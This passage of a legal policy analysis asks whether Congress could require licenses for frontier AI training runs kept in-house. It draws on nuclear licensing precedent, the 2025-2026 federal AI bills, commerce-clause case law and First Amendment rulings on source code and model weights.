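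McGowan thought the security standard reflected Congress's concern with keeping privately held nuclear material safe from "loss or diversion", and that an applicant should have to prove its plant secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". Similar wording in an AI statute could support rules against careless handling of weights. But under *Siegel*, an agency with such a broad mandate could also decide that defense against foreign spies was the government's job and leave it out of the license requirements. If Congress is worried about theft by foreign states, it would do better to name that threat in the law.

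*Siegel* is limited support for a broad delegation today. The court upheld the Commission's decision to regulate less than Siegel wanted, and he did not claim that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. Courts have since become more suspicious of agencies that claim sweeping authority under general statutory language.

At the end of 2024, Texas, Utah and the reactor developer Last Energy sued the NRC, arguing that it had no authority to require licenses for some very small reactors. Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature and two more developers, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, had joined the suit by the time of the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

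The Act covers equipment that the Commission determines by rule can use nuclear material in a quantity "of significance to the common defense and security", or in a manner that could "affect the health and safety of the public". A 1956 rule applied the license requirement to every civilian reactor. The developers argued that the Commission had ignored the limit Congress set, and that Last Energy's 20-megawatt design used too little uranium and had too many built-in safety features to meet the Act's criteria.

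The government replied mainly that the challengers had sued in the wrong court and decades too late, as Camacho (2025) reports in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*. It also argued that a 2024 law on advanced reactors presupposed the NRC's authority over microreactors. Developers with more experience with the NRC tended to oppose the suit because they feared different rules in every state.

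The parties settled on December 1, 2026, before any court decided who was right, and agreed to a dismissal that bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. According to secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), the NRC promised Deep Fission to work in good faith on a path to a license, but the promise is not enforceable and does not guarantee approval. Under the settlement, the companies can still challenge a new reactor rule that the NRC is preparing.

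An AI statute that required an agency to license models "of significance to national security" would be open to the same dispute. If the agency set a flat threshold, a developer could argue that its model was above it but harmless. Putting a threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute itself would remove that argument but would be less flexible. The plaintiffs never denied that Congress could have required a license for the smallest reactor.

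### Nuclear secrets and the First Amendment

The Act also controls information through a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. In his column *'Born Classified'*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained the government's theory that such information is secret from the moment it exists, whether or not an official ever stamped the document or anyone leaked it.

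The government used that theory in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied entirely on unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication, then issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that this was a prior restraint. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia).

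The injunction failed in practice. Other newspapers published the secret information, the government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the case is weak authority for censoring technical information. But it does show that a judge may accept such a restraint if the feared harm is extreme.

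Mark and Scher want to use the Act's secrecy rules as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. By that analogy, a license to train is like a reactor license, and a ban on publishing a new training method is like the order against Morland. Supporters of licensing can also use the outcome of that case to argue that a government that wants to stop weights from spreading has to act before they are published, and perhaps before training, because a court order cannot get them back afterward.

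### Uranium and computer chips

The nuclear industry began as a government monopoly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned the country's fissionable material and the facilities that produced it. The 1954 Act let private companies build reactors, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The first licenses opened a field that had been closed to business, and Congress could also set conditions on them because the government owned the fuel. An AI license would restrict companies that already train models without one, using their own equipment.

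This difference does not defeat the analogy, because the licensing requirement survived the end of government ownership, and Congress may regulate an industry that began in private hands. But the difference would matter to judges who give weight to history, as Judge Kethledge did when he upheld the ban on home distilling. The pathogen rules are better precedent on this point, since private and university laboratories held many of the listed organisms before they had to register.

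Nuclear law can also regulate the possession of materials. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have few civilian uses, so a rule on possessing them affects few people. Data center chips can be used to train a frontier model or to forecast the weather, so a license to own 100,000 of them would cover many companies that never train anything near the threshold. Congress would need to regulate the training run itself, and inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

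The most serious difference is what the technology produces. A reactor makes heat and electricity, so a company waiting for an operating license has little basis for claiming that the government has restricted its speech. A language model produces text, and its weights are a file that the developer could publish, like Morland's article. The reactor license is good evidence that Congress can require permission for dangerous private work, including work done in-house, but it does not rebut a developer's claim that training a model is protected speech.

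## The frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026, applied to a model trained and used in-house

No bill before Congress in early December 2026 would require a license to train a model the way the Atomic Energy Act requires one to build a reactor. The bills mostly control what a developer may do with a model once it exists. But several cover models that a company does not release, and one would bar large developers from working on a frontier model until they register with the government.

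### What each bill would control

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That pre-market requirement would not apply to a company that never offers its model, but the company might still have to take part in the testing program, because participation would be compulsory for any developer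 whose systems cross a compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill would not require approval before a model is released. The largest developers would have to hire private verification organizations to assess their safety measures, and the bill would license only those organizations. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency stop orders.

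Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since produced a revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first days of December. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement covers only release, so the company in the running example would never need a license, although Hashim and colleagues call the Act a full licensing regime.

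The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

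| Bill | What it would control | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (2024) | Release | A new Commerce Department office | Died in January 2025 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Release, after compulsory testing | Energy Department | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Registration before development; stop orders on development, internal use and release | Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Introduced, not passed |
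| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models but no binding safety standards | Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Trahan's version, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before internal use or release; limits on growth in capabilities | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators | Discussion draft, released December 2 |

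The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Duties for a company with no customers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest covers any entity that has trained or begun training a frontier model, meaning one above 10^26 operations. A developer becomes "large" if, together with its affiliates, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for the top tier are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

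Starting a year after the bill's enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Officials would have no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, so the requirement is registration rather than a license. It resembles the company ownership reporting requirement that the Eleventh Circuit upheld in 2025. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, or $290,000 for a 29-day training run.

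Whether the company in the example would have to register depends partly on how it got its chips. Suppose each costs $30,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent:

- 100,000 x $30,000 = $3 billion to buy the cluster
- 100,000 x 24 x 29 x $2 = about $139 million to rent it for the run

A company that bought its chips would pass the $1 billion threshold because the bill counts capital spending, but a company that rented chips for this one run would not. Even the company that bought chips would not have to register if it had little revenue, so a research laboratory funded by investors could train frontier models for years without registering.

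In every tier, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and obey emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals.

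An order would normally extend to any later model trained in substantial part on the outputs of the model it named. Once the Secretary had issued an order, this would close part of the distillation gap discussed under *Raich*, in which a company trains a large model privately and then sells a small one trained on its outputs. The bill ordinarily counts the computation used for a model's own training and later modification, but it does not mention computation used on a larger model whose outputs served as training data.

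Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. In the top tier, a private verifier would have to assess internal use as well as release, and report at least twice a year.

### Whether a private model is "used in commerce"

All these duties depend on definitions that mention commerce. A frontier developer must be "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the bill defines as a model that is "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and meets some technical criteria.

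The company should easily meet the condition on developers. In *United States v. Robertson* (1995), decided five days after *Lopez*, the Supreme Court held that an Alaskan gold mine was engaged in interstate commerce because its owner had bought equipment in Los Angeles, brought in workers from other states and taken some of the gold out of Alaska. The Court therefore did not need to measure the mine's effect on the national economy. The company in the example ships nothing, but it buys far more than the mine did.

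The condition on models is harder to meet. The company has not made its model available to anyone, so the government would have to show that the model is "used" in commerce. Courts read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce". As the Supreme Court explained in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), Congress normally writes "affecting" when it wants to use its full power over commerce.

The closest precedent is probably *Jones v. United States* (2000), in which a man threw a firebomb into his cousin's house in Indiana. The federal arson law covered buildings used in interstate commerce or in any activity affecting it. The government argued that the house qualified because its mortgage, insurance policy and gas supply came from other states. The Court unanimously disagreed, because "used" meant "active employment for commercial purposes" and the cousin only lived there.

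The company uses its model for a commercial purpose, so its argument against coverage is weaker than the homeowner's. But the FRONTIER Act lacks the arson law's extra words about activities affecting commerce. A court could reasonably hold that nobody uses the model in interstate commerce if only researchers in the same building query it, though a login from another state would probably count as such use. Coverage would then depend on where the staff work, which has little to do with the danger, and a company could avoid the law by keeping everyone on site.

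The government would reply that the bill refers repeatedly to internal use, so Congress must have meant to cover private models. That argument is fair but not decisive, because companies that sell frontier models also use them internally, often before release, and the provisions on internal use would still apply to that use. A court could therefore give effect to every provision and still hold that the bill does not cover a model used only in-house.

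Timing causes another problem. By the end of the tenth day, the cluster has performed about 3.5 x 10^25 operations, so the model is still below the threshold, and nobody has used it. Read literally, the bill does not let the Secretary suspend the model's development at this point, because it is not yet a frontier model. The government's best answer is that the definition of a developer includes one that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if a planned model counts as one. California's SB 53 is clearer, because it covers developers that intend to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

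Congress could fix both problems with a few words that cover models whose training or use affects interstate or foreign commerce, and training runs that a developer plans to take past the threshold. The bill's section on state laws already defines an AI developer to include one that trains a model "for internal use or for use by a third party".

### Applying the commerce power to the run

Suppose Congress made those changes and added a license to train. A court would then have to decide whether the Constitution allows it.

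The company's chips, much of its data and some of its staff came from other states or countries, and its electricity probably comes from an interstate grid. These purchases are good support for requiring the company to register and keep records, but weaker support for requiring a license, because the company completes most of them before the training run begins. The first *Stewart* opinion, later set aside, rejected a similar argument about gun parts.

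The size of the spending helps the government's case more, since a single $3 billion purchase of chips can affect the market by itself. But a second run on the same cluster needs mainly electricity, and 70,000 megawatt-hours at an assumed $60 each would cost about $4 million. If the government relied on purchases alone, its case would be weaker for every run after the first.

The market for computing time offers a better argument because it largely avoids the fungibility problem discussed under *Wickard*. Chip-hours are much closer to bushels of wheat than models are. The 29-day run uses about 70 million chip-hours, and developers rent the same kinds of chips from data centers in many states. By using its own cluster, the company avoids renting someone else's and keeps computing time worth about $139 million, at the assumed price, off the rental market. Both effects occur even when a run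 produces a model unlike anything on sale.

This argument would apply equally to a month of weather forecasting on the same chips. It shows that the training run is economic activity with a substantial effect on an interstate market, but it doesn't explain why Congress would single out training. Congress can cite the danger as its reason, since under *Darby* its motive for regulating commerce need not be commercial. The gap matters more under Scalia's approach in *Raich*, where the test is whether regulating local activity helps make a wider market regulation effective, because a safety license doesn't regulate the price or supply of chip-hours.

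The company presumably hopes its research will lead to something it can sell. If the model writes code for a later product, or designs the experiments behind a new drug, the training run is an early stage of production for an interstate market. That connection is weak for research that may never lead to a product, but much stronger for an AI developer that uses one model to build the next, the practice that SAFE's limits on growth are meant to control. A limit on inputs would also have a direct precedent in the wheat program, which restricted the acres a farmer could plant. A limit on capabilities would be newer, because officials would be restricting how good a product may become before anyone offers it for sale.

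Finally, the government could argue that a national scheme would not work if it left out in-house runs. SAFE would support this argument most, because it would set standards for models and test them before both internal use and release. MONITOR would support it less, because an in-house company would still need approval before releasing its model, so leaving it alone until then would not obviously defeat the scheme. Congress would have to explain why approval at release comes too late, for example because someone could steal the weights first. The July FRONTIER Act would support the argument least, since it lets companies sell frontier models without approval, although it regulates the same market through audits and reports.

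### The argument from federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws also have reason to call AI development interstate. They argue that a developer serving the whole country should not have to follow different rules in each state. In its framework, the White House calls AI development inherently interstate and asks Congress to override some of those rules.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. The July bill had no three-year limit but preempted less. Its preemption covered state rules on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside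 audits and verification, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it was aimed at.

The July bill would also have stopped states from requiring developers to register or get approval as a condition of training, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. Congress needs the same constitutional authority to preempt those state requirements as to create a federal license. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that a federal law can preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's listed powers and regulates private actors. If the commerce power did not extend to an in-house run, Congress could not license that run or stop California from licensing it.

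A developer that won a challenge to a federal license on this ground would therefore lose any federal protection against state rules on the same run. Statements by the White House or a trade association about AI in general would not bind the company in court, and they prove little about one private run. Still, the industry would find it awkward to challenge a federal license by calling training local if it had opposed California's rules by calling training interstate.

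The newer proposals reduce that risk for developers because they offer no such protection. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of MONITOR, SAFE or the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If a court held that a federal rule could not cover in-house runs, states could still regulate them.

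### The case against federal power

A developer challenging the license would do best to start with the activity itself, which is performing calculations on its own machines, in its own building, to answer its own questions. The government's arguments all depend instead on purchases the company has finished, chips it might have rented out, products it may sell one day, or a theft that has not happened. The developer would compare this reasoning to the chain of inferences that the Court rejected in *Lopez*, and would cite Chief Justice Roberts's warning in *NFIB v. Sebelius* against regulating people today because of what they will probably do later.

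The argument about computing time is the government's strongest, but it is also very broad, because anyone who uses their own machine instead of renting one keeps some business off a market. Justice O'Connor objected in *Raich* that this kind of reasoning makes almost everything economic. A judge who thinks the commerce power must have a limit might well set it at private research, particularly if Congress gave little explanation. The July FRONTIER Act contains no findings, although its sponsors could easily have recorded what frontier runs cost and where the chips come from.

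The developer's challenge would probably fail under current precedent. Under *Wickard* and *Raich*, a producer cannot escape federal power by deciding not to sell, and the developer is far more involved in interstate markets than Filburn or Raich was. The comparison with the health insurance case is also weak, because the developer chose to start the training run. To win on constitutional grounds, the developer would probably need the Supreme Court to narrow the older decisions.

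The company would have a better chance of winning on the wording of the statute. In *Jones*, the Court read the arson law narrowly, partly to avoid deciding whether Congress could make burning any private home a federal crime. A judge who doubted that Congress could regulate in-house training could likewise hold that nobody "used" the model in interstate commerce, and the company would win without a ruling on Congress's power. Under the July bill, a company could challenge a provisional stop order on constitutional grounds at once, but it would have to wait for a final order before making the statutory argument in court.

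### A laboratory, a university and a hobbyist

The commerce power very likely allows Congress to require a commercial laboratory to get a license before training a model, even one it never releases. The laboratory spends a great deal of money in the hope of profit, and each training run substantially affects the market for computing time. A statute that licensed only training would probably be upheld, though one that also regulated sales would be safer. The main risk to the government is a change in precedent.

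The state university from the *Lopez* discussion, which trains on donated chips and charges nobody, has a better argument against federal licensing. Congress could probably still require it to get a license under a statute that also regulates the sale and security of models. If the statute covered only training, the university would have a close to even chance of winning. A court might be reluctant to treat academic research as commerce merely because someone could have rented out the chips.

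The July FRONTIER Act would hardly affect the university, whatever the Constitution allows. The university paid nothing for the chips, so its spending would probably fall far short of the $1 billion that triggers registration. A model it uses only for unpaid research is probably not "used in" commerce, so the stop-order power would not cover it either.

A hobbyist is far below the threshold. One chip running at the speed in the example would take about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. If Congress lowered the threshold to 10^20, the same chip would cross it in three days. The government could then cite *Raich* and *Stewart*, which let it add up the effects of many people who make things at home. But it would probably lose without a believable reason to think that such small models could disturb the regulated market.

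A more realistic case is a hobbyist who downloads the published weights of a frontier model and fine-tunes them at home. The July bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the modified model is already above the threshold and the hobbyist has arguably trained a frontier model. Congress would have a much stronger claim to regulate this, because the result could be as capable as models on sale and easy to copy. The bill probably doesn't cover the hobbyist, since it applies only to entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and someone working on a model at home for fun hardly qualifies. If Congress broadened the commerce wording to cover private laboratories, it would have to decide whether to exempt hobbyists expressly.

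## Bernstein v. Department of State: licensing software and the rule against prior restraint

If the commerce power covers a training run, a developer would next argue that a license requirement forces it to get the government's permission to speak. It would first cite *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s, a mathematician challenged a federal rule requiring him to get a license before publishing encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. He won in the trial court and on appeal, but neither court's rulings bind other judges today.

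### Snuffle and the export rules

Daniel Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. It used a one-way hash function to encrypt messages. Such a function turns an input into a short output from which nobody can recover the input. Federal export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this made no sense, because a programmer could easily build encryption from a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

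Bernstein also described the method in an academic paper and in a set of English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a license to "export" the code, the paper, and the instructions. It stopped claiming that the paper needed a license only after he sued. The Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing in 1996 and kept the license requirement. "Export" included posting code on the internet where foreigners could get it. A printed book of source code was generally exempt, but the same text on a floppy disk was not.

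Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held in 1996 that source code is speech. She then struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint, and in 1997 did the same to the Commerce Department's. A Ninth Circuit panel affirmed her judgment 2–1 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999).

The Commerce Department could refuse a license whenever it thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Fletcher thought this standard hardly limited officials. The department had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal.

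The harder question was whether the license was closely enough connected to expression. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code, unlike a blueprint or a recipe, can make a computer do something, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes protection. Judge Thomas Nelson, in dissent, considered encryption code mainly a tool, since most people obtain it to use rather than read. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

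Fletcher stressed that much software is surely not expressive. She also gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. Mark and Scher overstate the decision when they say the Ninth Circuit ruled that object code is unprotected.

Four months later, Hug (1999), in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never happened because the dispute became moot. Fletcher's opinion is therefore not precedent even in the Ninth Circuit, though other courts still find it useful.

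### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. But it did not strike down the license requirement, and sent the case back for review under intermediate scrutiny. It held that a court should consider what the code can do when deciding whether the regulation is justified.

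*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Eric Corley had posted it on his website, and eight film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The trial judge ordered him not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it, and the Second Circuit affirmed the order. The court accepted that programmers can speak to one another in code, including object code, but upheld the ban because it was aimed at the program's ability to unlock a disc.

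*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a later ruling, explains that the Second Circuit's approach depends on whom the programmer is addressing. Under that approach, instructions to a computer are never speech, communication with a person who only uses the program may or may not be speech, and code that one programmer writes for another to read can be speech.

*Corley* helps a government that wants to control dangerous software, but it involved a court order against a known program after a trial. It did not approve a system that requires everyone to get an official's permission first. *Junger* involved such a system, but the Sixth Circuit never decided whether it was constitutional.

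### Computer files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files down, using the same export rules the department had initially applied to Bernstein. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit left the restriction in place while the company's lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented.

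According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the federal government settled with the company in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to give anyone in the state a digital file that could program a printer to make a gun, unless the recipient was a licensed gun manufacturer. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026.

Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code". To decide whether it covers a particular piece of code, a court must look at:

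- the code's technical form
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- the code's purpose
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company's complaint listed file formats without explaining what each file did, and the company declined a chance to add details. Krause therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection, because the court accepted that some code qualifies.

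In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed argues that Krause considered function too early. It points out that courts treat threats and incitement as speech, despite their practical effects, and then ask whether the government may punish them. On that view, which the court in *Junger* also took, what code does can justify a regulation but cannot exempt it from First Amendment review. A federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's factors two weeks after her ruling.

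The disagreement determines what an AI developer must show before the government has to justify a law. Under *Junger*, the developer would need to show only that the law restricted its source code, while Krause's test would require it to show that the law burdened an expressive use of the code. New Jersey filed its opposition at the Supreme Court in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) on November 25, and as of early December the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

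### Research papers and source code

A regime that controlled research papers would meet the most resistance. Fletcher had "no doubt" that requiring a license to publish mathematics containing equations would be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to judge the classification of AI research by the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and they doubt that a forecast of catastrophe would meet it without hard evidence.

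The government could cite the *Progressive* case, in which a trial judge blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher add that courts might give commercial research less protection than academic research. That seems doubtful for a scientific paper, since a company that publishes one is not advertising anything. In any case, a license to train need not affect papers unless officials require secrecy about a developer's methods as a condition of approval.

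Source code for training is probably protected too, according to Mark and Scher. Engineers write it in readable languages such as Python, discuss it with colleagues and learn many of the techniques in graduate courses. One argument against protection is that a company writes its training code mostly to run it and usually keeps it secret, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his. But the company's engineers read one another's code, and under *Corley* that can be speech between programmers.

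A developer could win this point and still need the license. Mark and Scher compare AI development to building a skyscraper. Architects and engineers exchange ideas through the plans, but the First Amendment does not protect the building's elevator shafts and fire exits. A training license requirement would likewise restrict running the code on a huge number of chips, but anyone could still write it, teach it or post it online. The company in the running example could publish its whole training program while waiting for permission to start the run.

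### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because nobody writes them, engineers do not discuss them number by number, and they serve to instruct a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches a similar conclusion. He says that anyone with basic Python can follow the code for a small model, but even an expert cannot interpret its weights without running the model or analyzing it by computer.

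He also answers the argument that weights are expressive because people can learn from them. If conveying information about itself were enough to make a thing speech, he argues, everything would be speech. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, he notes that handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and that robbing a bank can teach bank robbery.

There is still a case for protecting model weights. Judge Patel thought in *Bernstein* that even object code was a protected language, but Rozenshtein considers this a mistake that later courts were right not to repeat. An article in Lawfare describes a language model's weights as reflecting statistical properties of its training text. One could therefore call them scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, which researchers share although hardly anyone reads it raw. Rozenshtein accepts the resemblance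 but replies that people mainly use weights to run a model. Krause gives that reply some support by citing cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as tools, like a compass, even though the charts convey information.

The reply works for most people who download a model, but less well for a researcher who studies a model's internals and publishes the weights so that others can check the findings. Krause's test depends on context, so a court using it might protect that researcher but not a company that distributes the same file as a product.

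Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The government could still restrict the protest if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and went no further than necessary.

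All of these arguments are about distributing weights, so they matter mainly for a license to release.

### Whether a private training run is speech

The company's chips follow its program's instructions, doing arithmetic for 29 days to produce a file for other machines to use. Under *Corley*, instructions to a computer are not speech. Under Krause's test, the company would have trouble identifying a message or its recipient during the run.

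The lack of an audience does not settle the matter, since a law requiring a license to keep a diary would be unconstitutional even if only the diarist read it. But nobody at the company composes the weights in the way that a diarist puts her own thoughts into words. The company could say that its staff choose the training text and decide how the model should respond, which is a little like editing. That is a fair point about those choices, but a compute threshold does not restrict them.

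The company's stronger reply is that training is a necessary step in making speech. A right to publish newspapers would be worth little if the government could ban printing presses. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although buying ink is not speech. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit held that Illinois probably could not punish people for openly recording police officers at work in public, because the right to publish a recording depends on being able to make one. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) likewise lists AI's "builders" among the people the First Amendment protects.

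The developer would also quote *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Krause noted that the Court did not need that statement to decide the case, and she refused to treat all information as protected.

The problem with the reply is that nearly everything a publisher does is a step toward speech. A newspaper also needs a building, electricity and employees, but it still has to obey fire codes and wage laws. The ink tax was different because it singled out the press. A training license would look more like the tax if it applied only to language models, and more like a fire code if it applied to every run above 10^26 operations, including runs for models that forecast weather or design proteins.

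The Court in *Minneapolis Star* also objected that only a few large newspapers paid the tax, because Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year. A compute threshold likewise affects only a few large companies. The government would need to show that it chose the threshold because capability and danger tend to rise with computation, and not to burden particular developers.

The necessary-step argument also assumes that the finished model's output is speech, which is disputed. The argument is weaker still for an in-house model used to design chips or control laboratory equipment. A court would probably treat the company's training run as conduct and the license as an industrial permit, as long as officials did not use the license to influence the content of models' output.

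### When a permit system needs special safeguards

If a court decided that training involves speech, the licensing procedure would become very important. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The board would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure was unconstitutional. In Fletcher's summary of the ruling, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the courts must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that it may suppress the film.

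The third safeguard does not always apply. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, three justices would have excused the city from going to court, because a business that cannot open without a license has every reason to sue. A frontier developer with billions of dollars invested has at least as much reason. But the government could not safely omit the first two safeguards. The encryption rules lacked both, since an application could wait with the President indefinitely and no judge could review a refusal.

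Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), some permit systems are exempt from *Freedman*. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it because officials considered practical matters, such as whether somebody else had booked the park, and did not judge what anyone would say there.

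Mark and Scher take this to mean that a content-neutral permit system for the time, place and manner of speech needs no procedural safeguards, which goes a little too far. The Court said that even a content-neutral permit system needs standards clear enough to guide officials and allow real judicial review. Chicago's ordinance listed the grounds for refusal, set deadlines and required officials to give reasons. The encryption rules would probably have failed that test too. However, *Thomas* undercuts Fletcher's statement that prior restraint analysis applies equally to content-neutral rules.

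A license that depended only on computing power and physical security would resemble Chicago's park permit, except that a developer without a license could not lawfully carry out its training run anywhere in the country, while a group that cannot have the park on Saturday can usually hold its rally on another day. The comparison is weaker if officials consider what the model might write, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Mark and Scher accept that a court might consider such a test content-based, and the government should then expect to need *Freedman*'s safeguards.

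### Why unlimited discretion is the main danger

In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put sales racks on public property. He could refuse a permit by stating that it was not in the public interest. The Supreme Court held that even if a city may ban a form of speech for everyone, it may not let an official decide without any real standard who gets to use it. A newspaper that needs the mayor's approval may soften its coverage of him. If he refuses a permit for political reasons, a vague standard makes that almost impossible to prove.

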